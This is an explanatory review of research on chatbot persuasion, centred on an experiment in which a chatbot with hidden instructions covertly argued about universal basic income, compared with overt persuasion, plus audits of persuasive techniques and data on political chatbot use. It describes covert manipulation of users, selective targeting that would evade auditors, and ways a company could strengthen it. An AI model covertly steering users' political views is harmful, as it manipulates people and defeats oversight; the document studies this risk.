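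For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to get used to the service by doing everyday tasks with it, such as planning a trip. Those who already used another chatbot could bring over their preferences. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week on any subject.

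In the stealth group, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions about universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The chatbot argued against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents. A coin toss decided the side for neutral people. The chatbot was instructed to raise UBI only when a conversation already touched on topics such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. Another AI model checked how natural each mention was, and the service deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the hidden instructions.

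At the end, everyone answered three questions about UBI, had a short chat inside the survey, and answered the questions again. In one of the two comparison groups (632 people), the survey chatbot openly argued against each person's view of UBI. Everyone else chatted about autumn. The experiment therefore measured stealth and overt persuasion on the same issue and among similar people.

| | Eight weeks of stealth arguments | One overt conversation |
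|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

On a 0–100 scale, the overt conversation's effect would be about 12 points, close to what the large political experiments found. The stealth effect would be about 1 point. It was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned in advance to test for movement in one direction, and its confidence interval just touches zero. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, each with a single question about UBI, found no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

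Drop-out is unlikely to explain the difference. In each group, 81 per cent completed the final survey.

### Why the stealth effect was small

Many people in the stealth group never received an argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home screen. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. Reaching that share at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks. Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because it fits into many conversations. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion.

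A mention was also not always an argument for the assigned side. Mentions against UBI often began by acknowledging its benefits. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one conversation that argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The average effect on those who received such an argument is therefore:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.067 SD

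The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.136. The division assumes that the hidden instructions affected opinions only through these conversations. If vaguer mentions of UBI also changed some people's opinions, the true effect of each argument was even smaller.

The chatbot's failure to reach some people cut the effect roughly in half. The people it did reach moved only about a fifth as far as people who had the overt conversation (0.068 against 0.36), so the weakness of its arguments reduced the effect more than its limited reach did.

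In the stealth chats, the sentences naming UBI came to a median of only 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat, and they appeared in answers to questions about something else. Secrecy seems to have mattered less. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. It shifted opinions by 0.17 SD compared with a chatbot that gave both sides. The topics and comparison groups differed, but the result suggests that a chatbot can persuade people without announcing its aim if they are already discussing the subject.

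Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because people answered the questions minutes after it, while some had seen their last stealth argument weeks earlier. Among people who had a suitable opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This group was not random, since its members had chosen to talk about money or work that day. The researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later because the initial stealth effect was so small, and nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. If 40 per cent of the overt effect had remained after a month, as in some earlier experiments, it would have been about four times the stealth effect instead of ten times.

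People who heard more stealth arguments were not visibly more persuaded. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect on opinion was no larger in the top third. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because if each conversation had added the same small amount, the effects would have been about 0.05 SD in the top third and 0.02 SD in the bottom third, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

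### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased (by 0.12 SD) or seemed to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. All four differences were only just significant after correcting for the number of questions. Trust was an estimated 0.03 SD higher in the stealth group, and the confidence interval excludes a drop of more than 0.04 SD.

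So a company that monitored only trust would have missed that the hidden arguments made users slightly less keen on the product. The number of messages wouldn't have shown it either, since the stealth group sent about as many as everyone else. But the researchers paid people to have ten conversations a week, which would have kept some dissatisfied users from leaving.

The overt chatbot's attempt to persuade was much more obvious. Compared with the chat about autumn, people rated it 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD more biased, yet it moved their opinions about ten times as far as the stealth arguments did. Recognising the attempt did not stop it from working, though the experiments with warnings suggest that recognition may have weakened its effect.

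The figures also show how little the stealth arguments gained from being discreet. For both chatbots, the rise in perceived persuasive intent was about four times the shift in opinion:

stealth: 0.128 ÷ 0.034 = 3.8

overt: 1.55 ÷ 0.36 = 4.3

Relative to how much it changed opinions, the stealth chatbot aroused about as much suspicion as the overt one. This estimate is very uncertain, because the stealth chatbot's effect on opinion could be twice as large as measured or close to zero. The comparison is also imperfect because users were judging eight weeks with a service in one case and a single conversation in the other.

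People rated the overt chat 0.45 SD less favourably overall than the chat about autumn. That rating averages seven questions, including the ones about bias and persuasion, and the differences on those two could account for the whole gap. The gap therefore doesn't show that people enjoyed the overt chat less or learned less from it.

Velez and colleagues also used a reward model, a program trained on people's preferences between replies to predict which ones users will like. They took 437 messages that the stealth chatbot had answered with a mention of UBI, and had a model write new replies under the overt instructions. The stealth reply scored higher in 67 per cent of pairs, by an average of 0.41 SD. It scored higher in 80 per cent of the pairs where the overt reply brought up UBI, and about the same as the overt reply where it did not.

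A company that trained its chatbot to maximise such scores would therefore discourage the more forceful style. But these users had asked about something else, so a reply that turns into a case for UBI may score lower because it answers their question less well. The same arguments might score well with someone who had asked about UBI. The scores are also predictions, and no user rated these pairs.

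The experiment allows one direct test of whether people who view a chatbot favourably are easier to influence, because the researchers measured trust in the service before the hidden arguments began. The effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the service and 0.021 SD among those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). That p-value implies a confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.05 to 0.13 SD, so trusting users may have been several times easier to influence, or no easier.

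### Persuasive techniques in ordinary answers

A chatbot may also influence people when nobody has told it to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations began with questions based on popular posts from four Reddit forums about politics, mental health, marketing and simple explanations of difficult subjects. An AI model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, correcting or arguing.

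Of 7,657 chatbot replies, 7,654 contained at least one of the 40 techniques on the researchers' list, compared with 63.4 per cent of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. The models used logical appeals most often, in 68.9 per cent of their replies, while 22.6 per cent of the human comments contained them. People used negative emotions and personal experience more than the models did. The models also adapted to the subject, offering encouragement in 53.1 per cent of their replies in conversations about mental health but 19.6 per cent overall.

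The figure for chatbots is near-total largely because the definition is broad. A reply that explains why a tariff raises prices gives reasons, so it may count as a logical appeal even if the user only wanted an explanation. The audit did not record whether replies favoured one side of an issue or changed anyone's opinion. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five audited models, also identified the techniques in the models' replies, including its own. When two people coded a small sample of AI replies by hand, they agreed well overall but less well when each technique counted equally, which suggests that the rarer techniques were harder to recognise.

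The audit still matters for interpreting the UBI experiment. The control group's chatbot presumably also gave reasons and chose what to emphasise, so the 0.034 SD measures only what the hidden instructions added, not the total influence of two months of chatbot use. If all the major models tended to frame the economy similarly, comparing two versions of one chatbot would not detect the effect of that shared framing.

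### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

Four publications use Anthropic's data to show how often people raise politics with its chatbot Claude. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week in September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day in November. For the previous election, Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports what share of use across all the company's products was political.

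| Period | What counted | Share of conversations or use |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before the 2024 US election | Elections, all products | Just over 1% |
| April–May 2026 | Politics and public records as the topic, US | About 0.5% |
| September 2026 | Politics, policy or social issues, US | 5.75% |
| September 2026 | Elections or voting, US | 0.51% |
| September 2026 | Asking whom or what to vote for, US | 0.01% |
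| Election Day 2026 | Politics in a broad sense, US | About 10% |
| Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting, US | More than 5% |

Much of the variation comes from different definitions of a political conversation. The spring figure counts conversations mainly about politics, which ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The 5.75 per cent also includes conversations that touch on politics in passing, such as help with a government service. On the chatbot service that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74 per cent of conversations between August and September were about the midterms.

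A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If someone has 40 conversations a month, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being about an election, the chance of at least one such conversation is:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ = 18%

The real share of users is probably lower, because people who follow politics closely will account for many of the conversations. Velez and colleagues add that these people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

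Most users want information. In the spring data, nearly half of political conversations ended in an explanation and only 3 per cent in advice or a recommendation. Elections increase political use. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share of conversations rose by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20 per cent, relative to 22 states that voted later.

On Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times what it had been in September, which suggests that political conversations are not always rare. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing options or deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters know little about many of these, and chatbots have moved opinions most where views are less settled. An argument made on Election Day can also affect a vote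 even if its effect fades soon afterward.

### Whether experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Simon (2026) argues similarly in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. Simon accepts that AI can change minds in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part.

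Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the experimental results do not carry over to the real world at all. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7 per cent of those it targeted. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations gained a real audience.

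Some of this evidence concerns AI-made advertisements and fake social media accounts rather than extended conversations, such as a 14-minute discussion of housing policy. Election results are also an imprecise test, because many other things affect how people vote. The text messages come closest to the experiments, and the two-step formula predicts their failure. If everyone who replied had moved by 10 points, the average among targeted voters would have risen by only 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points, far too little to show up in a poll. The low response rate shows how rarely people received the argument, but is almost no help in judging whether those who receive one accept it.

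Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for experiments hold their beliefs less strongly than other people. That may be true, but it can't explain the gap in the UBI experiment, where volunteers from the same pool shifted their views by 0.36 SD in one conversation and 0.034 SD over eight weeks.

People who are more worried about AI persuasion can accept all of this and still draw different conclusions. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' view that the open question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use the capability. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even a small effect could matter in a close vote. Suppose 2 million of the 5 million people voting on a ballot measure use the same chatbot. If stealth arguments shifted 1 per cent of those users from one side to the other, the margin would change by 40,000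 votes.

That example uses assumptions that favour the chatbot. The confidence interval for the one-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and the researchers expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. In their experiment, the chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed. A company promoting one view would argue for it with everyone, including people who already agreed and whose opinions could shift less in that direction.

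A determined company could also use stronger methods than a paragraph of hidden instructions. It could train the model itself to be more persuasive, or raise its favoured subject more often. Influence could come from outside the company too, if political groups managed to plant biased material in the sources that chatbots search. Suppose a company reached every user instead of about half, and doubled the effect of each argument:

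1 × (2 × 0.068) = 0.14 SD

That would be four times the measured stealth effect, but still well under half the effect of the single overt conversation. The company would probably also lose some users, since even the restrained version made people slightly less willing to continue.

Velez and colleagues think outsiders could catch such an effort by regularly sending chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers became more political. This should work for a change that affects every user. Detection would be harder if the chatbot chose which users to argue with, as theirs did, because an auditor with a new account might never see the arguments that a long-standing user receives.

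The growth in chatbot use may matter more than any of these methods. The UBI chatbot had to wait for a chance to make its case and then do so in a sentence or two. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar ballot measure has chosen the subject and will probably read the whole answer. The stealth result is therefore weak evidence of how much a slanted answer would persuade that voter, and the overt conversation may be better evidence.
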